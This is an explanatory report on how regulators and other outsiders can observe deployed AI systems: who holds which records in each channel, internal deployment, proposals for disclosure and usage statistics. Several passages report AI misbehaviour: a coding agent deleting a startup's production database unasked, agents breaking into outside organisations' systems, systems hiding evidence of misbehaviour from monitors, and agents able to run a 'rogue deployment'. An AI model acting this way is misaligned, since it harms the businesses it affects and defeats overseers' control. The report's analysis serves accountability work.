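# Outside observability of AI systems deployed through private channels

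## What does it take to observe an AI deployment from outside?

The observability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is how well an outside party can work out what the deployed system did, for whom and with what effect. An outside party is anyone without access to the deployment's private records, such as a regulator, a researcher, a journalist or a person harmed. Deployment means putting a system to use, whether or not it is released to the public. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, count a system as deployed even when only the organisation that built it uses it. Models reach users through channels such as consumer apps, programming interfaces, cloud resellers and privately run copies, and the records of what happened mostly stay with the companies involved. According to *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026), several regulators rely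 on monitoring and incident reporting after release. This strategy works only if institutions can observe deployed systems, detect harm and preserve evidence.

### A deleted database

In late April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a terminal. This one was Cursor, a programming product, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* relays founder Jeremy Crane's account that one call to PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway, removed the database and its backups, and that the outage lasted 30 hours. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Nobody had told the agent to delete a database, but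 the request carried valid credentials, so Railway's system carried it out as it would have for an engineer or an automated script.

Anthropic, which trained the model, is the developer. A deployer is an organisation that puts a model to use in a product or in its own work, so PocketOS and the company behind Cursor are both deployers. Railway is neither a developer nor a deployer, because it only ran a service that someone else's agent used. Broadly, an incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts against its operator's intent or authority. This event fits that definition, though each law sets its own narrower one.

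A regulator asking what happened would want a log, a time-stamped record of what the system received, produced and did, and would probably find pieces of one in several places. Railway has the command, which, as Abdelwahab prints it, consists of an address, a credential and an instruction to delete one storage volume. It doesn't include the name of a model, product or task. According to Chan and colleagues, the deployer generally has access to all of the agent's outputs, while a service provider knows only the part that concerns its own service. The deployer can in principle also see the agent's inputs, but it may choose not to keep them, to protect its users' privacy.

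### Why testing before release does not answer the question

Developers test their models before release, and a good test might have shown that this one sometimes takes destructive shortcuts, but it could hardly have predicted the outage. Until that week, deletions sent through Railway's programming interface took effect immediately, while users who made the same deletions on its dashboard had 48 hours to undo them. Railway has since added the same delay to the interface. If the same model had sent the same command a week later, it would have caused only a nuisance, and developers cannot detect that difference by testing the model alone.

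Chan and colleagues note that after testing, users and deployers also train the model further, connect it to outside tools, and write software that chains its calls together so that it pursues goals better. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), add that a model may behave differently on two runs with the same input. They also note that some models have detected when they were being evaluated, and may therefore act differently in real use.

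Scale is a further difficulty, because a failure rate too low to show up in testing can still produce many failures in deployment. Suppose a developer runs *n* independent test tasks and sees no destructive act. The highest failure rate *p* compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* of roughly 3/*n*. Ten thousand clean runs are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3 in 10,000. If customers then give the model a million tasks a day, up to about 300 destructive acts a day would be consistent with the test result. The calculation also makes the generous assumption that the test tasks resemble the real ones.

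Tests are still worth running because they can catch a fault before it harms anyone, which observation in use often cannot. Rao and colleagues want to combine the two, using findings from real use to shape the next round of tests.

### Three kinds of information

Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, sort what there is to know about deployed systems into three kinds:

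- Model integration and usage information is about how models get built into products: which application companies use which model, in which industries and at what volume. The companies that host models usually have it.
- Application usage information is about what happens inside those products. It comes from logs, user feedback and field tests, and application developers usually have it.
- Impact and incident information is about what follows, from effects on employment to individual accidents. It includes near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Much of it comes from watching the world rather than from any company's files.

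*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still uses this classification. Rao and colleagues choose a narrower scope to keep the problem tractable. They study the monitoring of a system and whatever it directly interacts with, but not the spread of AI through the economy.

A regulator with only integration data might learn that a large share of small software firms run coding agents on the same model. That would be a reason to worry about a shared fault and to examine the sector more closely. But the regulator couldn't tell from this data whether any agent had deleted anything.

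The regulator would learn more from usage data alone. A full record of the Cursor session should show the agent sending the deletion and Railway's system confirming it. But the record may not show what harm the deletion caused. Abdelwahab says that a programming interface may treat a company's live system and its test copy the same way, even though the business depends on the live one. The regulator has to talk to PocketOS and its customers to find out which one the agent affected and who was harmed.

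Incident reports have the opposite weakness, because they start from the harm and lack a denominator. The number of reports that reach the public is roughly

reports = tasks performed × harmful events per task × share of events that someone reports.

In an invented example, reports of AI agents deleting databases rise from 10 one year to 20 the next. If the agents did the same amount of work in both years, and people reported the same share of accidents, the danger per task doubled. If the work tripled and the reported share stayed the same, the danger per task fell by a third. If the work tripled and publicity also doubled the reported share, the danger per task fell by two thirds. The rise in reports fits all three explanations, and only usage data, plus some estimate of under-reporting, can distinguish them.

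This is why Stein and colleagues call for "interconnected" monitoring, which links the kinds of information to one another and then to a remedy. Their precedent is the US Food and Drug Administration, which connects a drug's effects across a population to individual doctors' observations, and can then add a warning label or take the drug off the market. In their position paper, they claim only that such monitoring has been "at least partly effective" in other industries, but the logical point about denominators does not depend on the precedent.

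### Four tests of a record

Even a regulator with all three kinds of information may find that the records are wrong, incomplete, inaccessible or late. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had this problem in the stock market. In its *Consolidated Audit Trail* rule (2012), the SEC wrote that its staff had to "cobble together disparate data" from many separate systems, and it ordered the exchanges to plan a single trail of orders and trades across all venues. The SEC also wrote that its oversight depends on the accuracy, completeness, accessibility and timeliness of data, and these four qualities apply almost unchanged to AI deployments.

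Accuracy is whether the data about a particular event are correct. Public accounts of the PocketOS incident disagree even about whether the company lost its data. An AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), lists "significant data loss". Abdelwahab writes that Railway recovered the database and that the customer has all its data back. They could both be right if they describe different days. Crane reported that the backups were deleted, while Abdelwahab says that the command made them look unavailable and that Railway keeps separate disaster copies elsewhere. Crane was a harmed customer and Railway sells hosting, so each had a reason to present events in their own favor, and outsiders have no log to check the accounts against.

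Sources disagree even on the date of the incident. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page gives 24 April. A press report in the same collection, *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), gives "Friday, April 25", although 25 April 2026 was a Saturday. The difference doesn't affect anyone's view of the incident, but matching Railway's records with Cursor's would require the time to the second.

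Completeness depends on whether the data cover all the activity of interest and whether they are detailed enough. For this one event, the command is public but the full session is not. The data are much less complete on the larger question of how often agents do such things. The PocketOS incident became public because the company's founder wrote a long post about it on X. Rao and colleagues record that one participant at NIST's 2025 workshops complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. Railway's repair may make the data even less complete, because an engineer who can reverse a mistaken deletion within 48 hours has little reason to tell anyone about it.

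To judge accessibility, the SEC asked how practical it is to assemble and reconcile the data, and whether every appropriate regulator can get them. In the PocketOS case, a regulator would have to approach four companies, each with its own systems, and then work out which entries belong to the same event. Some of these companies might be unable to share their data. Rao and colleagues cite Pratt and Tanjaya, who found that activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot lawfully share without consent, and that privacy promises to business customers may also block sharing.

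Timeliness concerns when the data become available and how long they take to process. Crane posted about the PocketOS deletion the day after it happened, but that accident stopped a business, so somebody was bound to notice. A less visible set of incidents took months to surface, even though the developer had the evidence throughout. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to Mint's *FTC launches probe into OpenAI, Anthropic over ‘rogue’ AI agents*, the earliest of these incidents dated from April, and the company discovered them by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs.

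### Self-monitoring, confidential access and publication

A record can pass all four tests for one reader and fail all four for another. Discussions of AI "monitoring" or "transparency" often fail to distinguish three arrangements that let different people observe a deployment.

Some companies monitor their own AI systems. Anthropic's review of its test runs was self-monitoring, as was the work that led Railway to change its interface. Self-monitoring can be thorough and can lead to quick fixes, but outsiders learn nothing from it unless the company chooses to share what it finds. It also covers only the information each company holds. One participant in the NIST workshops asked how anybody could trust internal compliance monitoring "when there are many compliance failures", and Rao and colleagues do not answer the question.

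Confidential access means a regulator sees records the public does not. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes an example from the European Union. The AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for general-purpose models, issued its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, less than a month after its powers began. One set of requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. A company that provides incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine. The Commission did not publish the recipients' names.

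Six weeks later Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the Commission's inquiries to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had hacked outside organisations that summer. According to the summary of that reporting in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had judged the documents the two companies volunteered to be insufficient. Legal experts dispute whether the EU's AI Act applies to such incidents, so even a regulator with formal powers may not be sure which records it can demand. In the United States, a senior Federal Trade Commission official told Reuters on 30 September that the agency planned to issue formal demands for information and compel testimony from AI executives, as Mint reported.

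A regulator can know about AI incidents that the public does not. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes a Commission official who said that the two companies had told the Commission of the incidents "bilaterally before they become public". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends adverse event reporting partly because it narrows the information gap between government and industry. A car rental firm that lost a weekend's bookings belongs to neither group, and a confidential report does not help it unless the regulator acts or publishes.

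Publication makes information available to anyone, and it need not involve a regulator. Crane's post and Railway's reply were both publications, but each author chose what to include. Fuller publication has risks. Stein and colleagues warn that attackers can learn from published figures on misuse, and that a duty to report misuse may tempt companies to detect less of it. They also note that conflicts between commercial activity and public safety have emerged where governments promised companies full confidentiality for this kind of monitoring.

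## Who holds the records in each deployment channel?

Suppose an accountant at a small company asks an AI agent to find and pay an overdue invoice from the company's paper supplier. The agent searches the company's email, opens a forged invoice and instructs the bank to pay it, which sends the money to a fraudster. An investigator would want the prompt (what the accountant asked), the output (what the model wrote), the tool calls (the agent's commands to the mailbox and the bank), the user's identity and the effect (the missing money). The bank has a record of the payment whichever channel the accountant used to reach the model, but who has the other records depends on the channel.

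### The developer's app and its programming interface

In the developer's own app, one company holds nearly all of the record. Stein and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT, for which OpenAI is the developer, host and application provider. Such a company has the accountant's account details, the conversation and the commands that the agent sent through the app. It probably won't learn that the invoice was forged unless somebody complains.

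Users have considerable control over how long this record lasts. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, a conversation that a consumer deletes disappears from the chat history immediately and from the company's back-end storage within 30 days. If an accountant deletes the chat, an investigator therefore has at most 30 days to request it. Under the October 2025 terms, consumers who let Anthropic train on their chats agreed to storage for up to five years.

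A programming interface (API) lets a customer's own software send requests to the model. If the accountant's employer built its payment agent this way, the developer receives the prompt and the output, but it may know only which company's account they came from. The customer's software also carries out the model's tool requests and sends back the results, so the developer can see that the model asked for a payment and what the software reported afterwards. To find out exactly what the software sent to the bank, an investigator needs the customer's log or the bank's.

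In *How long do you store my organization's data?*, Anthropic commits to deleting API inputs and outputs within 30 days. It makes exceptions for services whose retention the customer controls, separate agreements with a customer, enforcement of its usage policy and legal requirements. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, unless the law requires longer, according to its terms as quoted in Physea Labs' *How long do vendors keep your data*. If the real paper supplier waits six weeks before asking for payment, neither developer is likely to still have the request.

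Some customers arrange for the developer to keep even less. Under zero data retention, as defined in Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company stores no customer data after it returns the response, except to comply with the law or combat misuse. Anthropic limits the arrangement to the API and to products that run on a business customer's API key, unless the two sides agree otherwise. Even under this arrangement, files that a customer uploads for repeated use stay until the customer deletes them. If the forged invoice was uploaded this way, it could still be on Anthropic's servers after the instruction to pay it is gone.

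Customers also cannot have zero retention on every model, because Anthropic requires limited retention and review for what it calls Covered Models as part of its safety work. According to Anthropic's instructions, a customer with a zero-retention agreement has to turn retention on for each workspace in which it wants to use such a model, but can leave its other workspaces as they were. A developer can evidently insist on keeping logs when it sees a safety reason, though the logs still go only to the developer.

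### Cloud resellers, business products and private copies

Many companies prefer to buy access to a model from the cloud provider that already runs their servers. Stein and colleagues give the example of Mistral Large, which the French developer Mistral built and Microsoft hosts on its Azure cloud. Microsoft receives and processes the requests, and Mistral may never see them. But Anthropic's retention settings also apply to customers who reach its models through Claude Platform on AWS, Amazon's cloud. An investigator would have to read the contract to find out who has the accountant's prompt, because the name on the cloud bill isn't enough to tell.

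The accountant might instead use bookkeeping software with an agent built in. The software's vendor knows who the accountant is and what the agent did inside the product. The company that hosts the underlying model also receives the text, but Stein and colleagues note that users and application developers often expect privacy from the host. The host may still analyse the data anonymously for safety or commercial reasons. It probably knows that the vendor is its customer but doesn't know which small company is using the software. The accountant may not know which model the software uses, and so which developer to complain to.

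Retention in business products varies widely. Anthropic says that in its own products, for example, chats and files follow the customer organisation's policy unless a user deletes them sooner. For agent sessions that run on employees' machines, Anthropic stores transcripts for six years by default, or for 30 days if the customer has switched on Anthropic's arrangement for health data. Sessions that run in the cloud have no default retention period.

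One program can fall under several of these rules. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, comes under the consumer terms if a programmer uses it with a personal subscription. With a business account, the transcript may last six years, and with an API key under zero retention, Anthropic may keep nothing. An investigator could know the program, the model and the exact time of an incident and still not know whether a record existed.

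An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. If the accountant's employer runs such a model on its own machines, the employer has the prompt, the output and the tool calls, and the developer has none of them. The employer decides how long to keep the records, and may never have turned logging on. Stein and colleagues point out that a company can also run an open-weight model through a cloud provider or on rented servers, where a host still receives usage data. Use on private hardware is harder to observe because the hosts may be numerous and small, and no regulator could easily collect data from them all.

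The table applies the example to all six channels. In the last row, the accountant works for the developer itself.

| Channel | Who has the prompt and output | Who has the tool calls | Who knows the user | Who sees the effect | How long records last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's app | Developer | Developer; the bank has its own part | Developer | User and bank | Anthropic removes deleted chats from storage within 30 days |
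| Programming interface | Developer and customer | Customer; the developer sees the model's requests | Customer | Customer and bank | Up to 30 days by default at Anthropic and OpenAI; zero under some contracts |
| Cloud reseller | Host and customer; sometimes the developer | Customer; the host sees the model's requests | Customer | Customer and bank | Depends on the contract; Anthropic's settings apply on Claude Platform on AWS |
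| Business product | Vendor and model host | Vendor | Vendor and the user's employer | Employer and bank | Depends on vendor and customer; six years by default for transcripts of Anthropic's local business sessions |
| Open-weight copy on private machines | Whoever runs it | Whoever runs it | Whoever runs it | Whoever runs it, and the bank | Whatever the operator chooses |
| Internal use | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer and bank | Whatever the developer chooses |

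In the first five rows, the people who see the effect are mostly outside the AI industry. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of companies and civil society groups, finds it difficult to establish who should track and disclose what happens after a model's release. The paper supplier, for example, may be the first to notice that something is wrong, but it has no contract with any of the AI companies and no log to look at.

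### What keeps the records apart

Customer confidentiality is the most common obstacle to outside observation. A business that sends a vendor its invoices, contracts and customer lists expects the vendor to keep them private, and few businesses would use the product otherwise. Confidentiality protects both users and companies, since the same prompt can contain a person's salary and a firm's pricing. But third parties, such as the paper supplier, have a harder time seeing the records as a result.

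Zero-retention contracts protect users further, because nobody can leak, steal or demand a record that doesn't exist. But they also leave the developer without evidence if its model misbehaves. That could benefit the developer, though Anthropic's insistence on retention for some models suggests that it also sees the missing records as a problem. Customers can still keep their own logs, so a regulator could preserve evidence without ending zero retention by requiring them to do so. Customers are also better placed than the developer to record what their tools did.

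Privacy law mainly protects individuals. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, bars companies from keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires. But the regulation lets a company process personal data when EU or national law requires it to, so privacy is a weaker objection to a legal reporting duty than to a voluntary data exchange.

Trade secrets mainly protect companies. Stein and colleagues list data that governments might request, such as how much each industry or region uses a model and for what purposes. The drawback they note is that these figures might reveal gaps in the market to competitors. They don't list privacy as a drawback, presumably because a total for the insurance industry doesn't reveal anything about any one person. They also suggest that limited publication might promote useful competition, since only the established companies have the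 figures now.

This gives a rough way to tell the two interests apart. An objection to sharing a record is probably about users if removing names and conversations would resolve it. If the company still objects to releasing the totals, it is probably protecting its business. The distinction isn't perfect, because in a very small industry a total can reveal what one firm is doing.

Competition law is harder to classify. In the United States and the EU, it can penalise rivals for exchanging commercially sensitive information, such as prices or plans, because this helps them collude against their customers. Two cloud providers that wanted to match their logs would have to leave those details out or use an intermediary. But these limits apply to exchanges between rivals, so they give neither provider a reason to withhold logs from a regulator.

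When a government uses a model for secret work, the logs are classified to protect the state, and only people with the right clearance can read them. This may exclude the regulator responsible for AI as well as the public. Developers also cite security to withhold their own unclassified records, arguing that details of their safeguards would help attackers. This argument matters most in the channel where the developer is its own customer.

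### Internal use

Internal use is a developer's use of its own models, often unreleased ones. The developer has the whole record, so an investigator wouldn't need to match logs from different sources, but outsiders may not know there is anything to investigate. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) contrasts this with public release, which produces user reports, press coverage, independent research and scrutiny from competitors even when the developer discloses nothing.

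A developer that holds the whole record may still miss what is in it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports in its *Updates* that a staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at OpenAI in October 2026 also found several. METR now argues that developers should treat monitoring tools as security-critical, because AI systems are beginning to hide evidence of their own misbehaviour. An agent that can edit the company's code may also be able to access the software that monitors it.

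The period between first use and announcement varies, and outsiders usually learn its length afterwards, if at all. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) work out the dates for Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities. An early version was available internally from 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April, but supplied it only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launch.

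Delaney and colleagues think that these periods have become shorter, but their evidence is thin. They cite three weeks of testing for GPT-5 and acknowledge in a footnote that this was only how long METR had access, so OpenAI may have used the model for longer. More recent evidence suggests otherwise. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026. Outsiders learned of them from METR on 5 November, when the oldest had existed for at least three months.

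*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by the AI safety research organisation Apollo Research, was an early attempt to explain why regulators should care about a channel with so few users. Apollo argued that internal systems may run with weaker safeguards than public ones and may have access to the company's code and infrastructure, and that the company may use them for especially consequential work, above all AI research. Its main fear was a loop in which a model helps to build its successor, which then helps to build the next model. A model that secretly pursued its own goals could tamper with the training of later ones, while people found the process increasingly hard to follow. Apollo also warned that a company, or a few people inside it, could gain enormous power from such systems before anyone outside noticed.

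In April 2025 this argument relied heavily on forecasts about the systems of 2030. Its first step is now routine. Anthropic's leadership estimates that Claude writes more than 90% of the company's code, The Decoder reports. The later steps don't necessarily follow, because people may still choose the experiments and check the results. To find out whether they do, an outsider would need internal records, because testing the public model can't settle it.

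Apollo defined internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, reject this definition because it leaves out models that do sensitive work inside the company but are also available to customers. They define the category by the work instead, so it includes any model that a developer uses for tasks such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure. Their definition seems better for the purpose, because selling public access to a model doesn't make it safer for that model to rewrite the developer's training code.

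### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper examined AI rules that US and EU lawmakers adopted or proposed in 2025 and found three gaps in how those rules treat internal use.

One problem is that the rules' scope is unclear. Some rules take effect only when a developer supplies a model to somebody else. Others refer to "extensive" internal use without defining it, so a developer can't tell whether that means the number of users, the length of time or how much the company relies on the results. Kwon and Casper accept that the line is hard to draw, because a developer using a model for research is both getting work done and testing the model's performance, and a strict rule might burden harmless experiments.

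Another gap is that companies assess and report on internal systems at fixed times, while the systems change continually. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then retrains daily throughout February, with new tools and tasks. By March the system may be much more capable. If the company judged each change too small to report, the regulator hears nothing until the next periodic summary. Public products change too, but customers who depend on them press developers to issue stable versions, and outsiders can examine each new version when it comes out.

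The remaining gap is regulators' lack of information, which Kwon and Casper regard as a circular problem. A regulator can demand documents only from a company that the law covers, but coverage may depend on how much computing power the company used in training or what its models can do, which only the company knows. This argument is strongest for unknown developers. Regulators already know who the leading developers are and can write to them, but they don't know which models those companies are running this month and couldn't learn this from a register of developers.

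### Why developers keep internal use private

Charnock and colleagues discuss the objections a developer might raise to disclosure. Figures on computing power could reveal its research strategy, including the start of a large training run long before release. A description of how its staff use models could give competitors ideas. Learning that one company had shifted computing power towards internal research might lead others to do the same. Details of safeguards could help an attacker, or a misaligned model that read them, evade those safeguards. Admitting that agents work with little human oversight could attract attention from regulators and the press.

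These reasons deserve different weights. Secrecy about safeguards can protect the public, and METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) accepts that transparency sometimes trades off against security. The point about a race is also partly a public concern. Secrecy about strategy and working methods protects the company's investment, which is legitimate but doesn't justify keeping a regulator uninformed. The wish to avoid scrutiny has the least merit, since scrutiny is the purpose of disclosure. Charnock and colleagues admit that their proposals can't remove this concern, but reply that developers benefit from finding dangerous practices early. That is true, but it supports internal audits more than disclosure to outsiders.

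### Proposals for disclosure

Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report facts about capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. On capabilities, a developer would report its internal models' scores on a few relevant benchmarks and the share of its internal computing for running models that they use. It would update the scores with each major internal model or every 90 days, whichever came sooner. On usage, it would report what tasks the models do, whether they typically run for seconds, minutes, hours or days without human steering, and what proportion of changes to its training process a human expert reviews. The safety and governance facts include whether the developer logs interactions, whether it has tried to fool its own monitors, which uses it prohibits and roughly how many employees have access.

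Some of these would be useful even as rough public figures. For example, an agent that runs for days can do much more before anyone intervenes than one that stops every few minutes, and a company could disclose roughly how long its agents run without revealing much about how it trains its models. For the more sensitive items, Charnock and colleagues suggest delaying publication, normalising the figures, or disclosing them only to regulators and to outside reviewers who have signed confidentiality agreements.

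Delaney and colleagues ask developers to write a risk report that uses both facts and reasoned argument to explain why internal use of a model is acceptably safe. The report deals separately with a model that misbehaves on its own initiative and an employee who misuses it. For each, the developer considers whether the model or employee could do serious harm (means), would be inclined to (motive), and would be able to despite the controls (opportunity). The developer must also present the strongest arguments against its own conclusion and explain any evidence it leaves out. It should list unauthorised actions by its models even where no great harm followed, so the report would include many near misses. The developer would give the regulator details of its defences against employees in a confidential annex, because a malicious employee could use them as a guide.

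A developer would have to report when it started using a system riskier than any it had released, for example because it was more capable or had fewer safeguards. If the new system seriously undermined the previous safety argument, the report would be due within 14 days. A quarterly report would cover smaller changes that add up over time.

Counting from 24 February, the 14-day rule would have required a report on Mythos Preview to a regulator by 10 March, four weeks before the public announcement. Quarterly reports alone might have missed the whole 42 days between 24 February and the announcement. If that period started at random within a 91-day reporting cycle, the chance of a reporting date falling inside it would be 42/91, or about 46%.

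The 14-day rule lets the developer decide whether its old safety argument still holds, which Kwon and Casper would recognise as a weakness. The regulator also receives the developer's account of the evidence and has to judge whether it is fair. METR's reviews of the risk reports Anthropic already publishes give some idea of how hard that judgment would be.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. METR could examine the survey more closely than an ordinary reader because it had a non-public supplement that included the survey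 questions.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public sentence was defensible, but a reader would hardly have guessed 1.97 from it. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

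On 5 November 2026 METR published a much deeper study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reproduces METR's list of what it saw, which includes test scores for unreleased models, measures of computing power and algorithmic efficiency, spending on agents, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research.

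METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to publish its overall conclusions, to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Its findings did depend on that material.

Outsiders can still check a little of the reasoning. The public version includes an estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). But the scores come from Anthropic's own version of a public index, and some are for models that nobody outside can test. METR acknowledges, in the German translation of the report reprinted in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that much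 of the hidden evidence allowed several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than METR considers ideal. Because the figures are hidden, readers can't work through the alternative interpretations to check whether METR chose well.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. If he is right about the roadmap, the public also has an interest in the secrecy. Neither reason explains why a regulator with a duty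 of confidentiality shouldn't see the evidence. The newsletter's author suggests that Congress should ask for the full report.

Companies do not always insist on heavy redaction. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risks from their internal agents. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes access to the companies' most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used them. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. Although this result was unflattering, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it notes. The difference may be due to the subject. The pilot study was about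 whether agents could escape control, while the November assessment was about how fast Anthropic's research was moving and why, which is what its competitors would most like to know. In both cases, METR saw the records because the companies agreed to show them.

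## What can outsiders measure today, and what do they miss?

Outsiders without METR's access must rely on public material: usage statistics from developers, traffic figures from services that route requests to many models, surveys of firms, registries of agent tools, scorecards, and incident databases that draw on press reports. This material shows a good deal about what people use AI for, but much less about how often AI causes harm.

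### Developers' usage studies

The most detailed figures come from the developers. Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations every day for the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, whereas each earlier edition used a seven-day sample. It can now track usage by the hour. For example, personal conversations rise from about 35% of the total on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. The June report doesn't give a single overall sample size, but an edition using February data covered one million conversations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. The API figures include only requests sent directly to Anthropic, so they omit customers who reach Claude through a cloud reseller.

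Anthropic also linked the survey answers of about 9,700 users to their sessions. This comes close to the interconnected monitoring that Stein and colleagues want, because it connects what people did with the model to what they say happened afterward. But the questions were about pay, job security and the meaning of work, not accidents. The linked sample also leaves out anyone with fewer than five sessions, and only 12% of the people in it are women.

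OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated on 26 October, covers ChatGPT messages from July 2024 to September 2026. It includes the free plan and the three paid plans that individuals usually manage for themselves. It excludes enterprise accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so OpenAI warns that the data probably underrepresent business and technical use. OpenAI publishes separate figures on organisations. Without Codex, outsiders can't use the individual data to measure how often coding agents delete databases.

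Developers have published little on internal use. One exception is *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, in which Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. This suggests to an outsider that people at Anthropic can't be reading most of what the agents do, but it doesn't show what the agents did or how often they got it wrong.

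### How to publish statistics without publishing conversations

OpenAI and Anthropic both use software to analyse conversations, then release only totals. OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* describes the process for an edition covering data up to December 2025. OpenAI drew about 100,000 conversations from each of 18 months. A language model removed personal details, and OpenAI separated the text from the user's account. Classifiers then assigned each message to a category from a fixed list, such as a type of work activity, using up to ten earlier messages as context. No researcher read the messages. Anthropic similarly asks Claude set questions about anonymised transcripts, such as whether a conversation was for work, study or personal use, and groups similar requests into clusters.

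A total can still expose somebody if the group is small. If only one user in a small town asked about a rare disease, a table of topics by town might identify the patient. The publisher can set a minimum group size and withhold totals for smaller groups, or merge small groups into larger ones. In its survey, Anthropic combined occupations that had few respondents with others that had similar exposure to AI.

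OpenAI also adds random noise to its figures, using a method called differential privacy. In the standard definition, adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε. The publisher chooses ε, and a smaller value gives more privacy. If each person can add at most one to a count, noise with a typical size of 1/ε is enough to meet this definition. With ε = 0.1, the noise is about 10, which hardly affects a count of 12,000 but makes a count of 4 useless.

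Reporting only on groups above a minimum size can also hide incidents. Suppose that 12,000 people used an agent to pay invoices last month and that four of the agents paid a forged one. A minimum group size of 50 would remove those four cases or merge them into the 12,000, even if the developer had no wish to conceal them.

Outsiders can't check the published totals because they don't have the conversations. They could repeat OpenAI's test of its classifiers, which compared them with human judgements on WildChat, a public collection of chats whose users agreed to share them. But those users were talking to a third party's chatbot, and the classifiers may be more or less accurate on ordinary ChatGPT messages. OpenAI also chooses what to leave out of its sample. In the edition to December 2025, it excluded minors, users who had opted out of training, deleted conversations, and accounts it had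 deactivated or banned. The exclusion of banned accounts is a serious gap for anyone studying misuse, since misuse is a common reason for a ban.

Comparing usage across companies has limited value for outsiders. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) compares several usage studies. Computing and mathematical work makes up about 37% of use in the ChatGPT study and 36% in the study of Claude's app, but only 6.5% in Microsoft's study of Bing Copilot. Microsoft's method spreads a generic activity across several occupations, which makes differences between occupations look smaller. The studies also cover different months. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the gap reflects differences in what people did, and the close match between ChatGPT and Claude could be partly coincidence.

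### Routers and surveys

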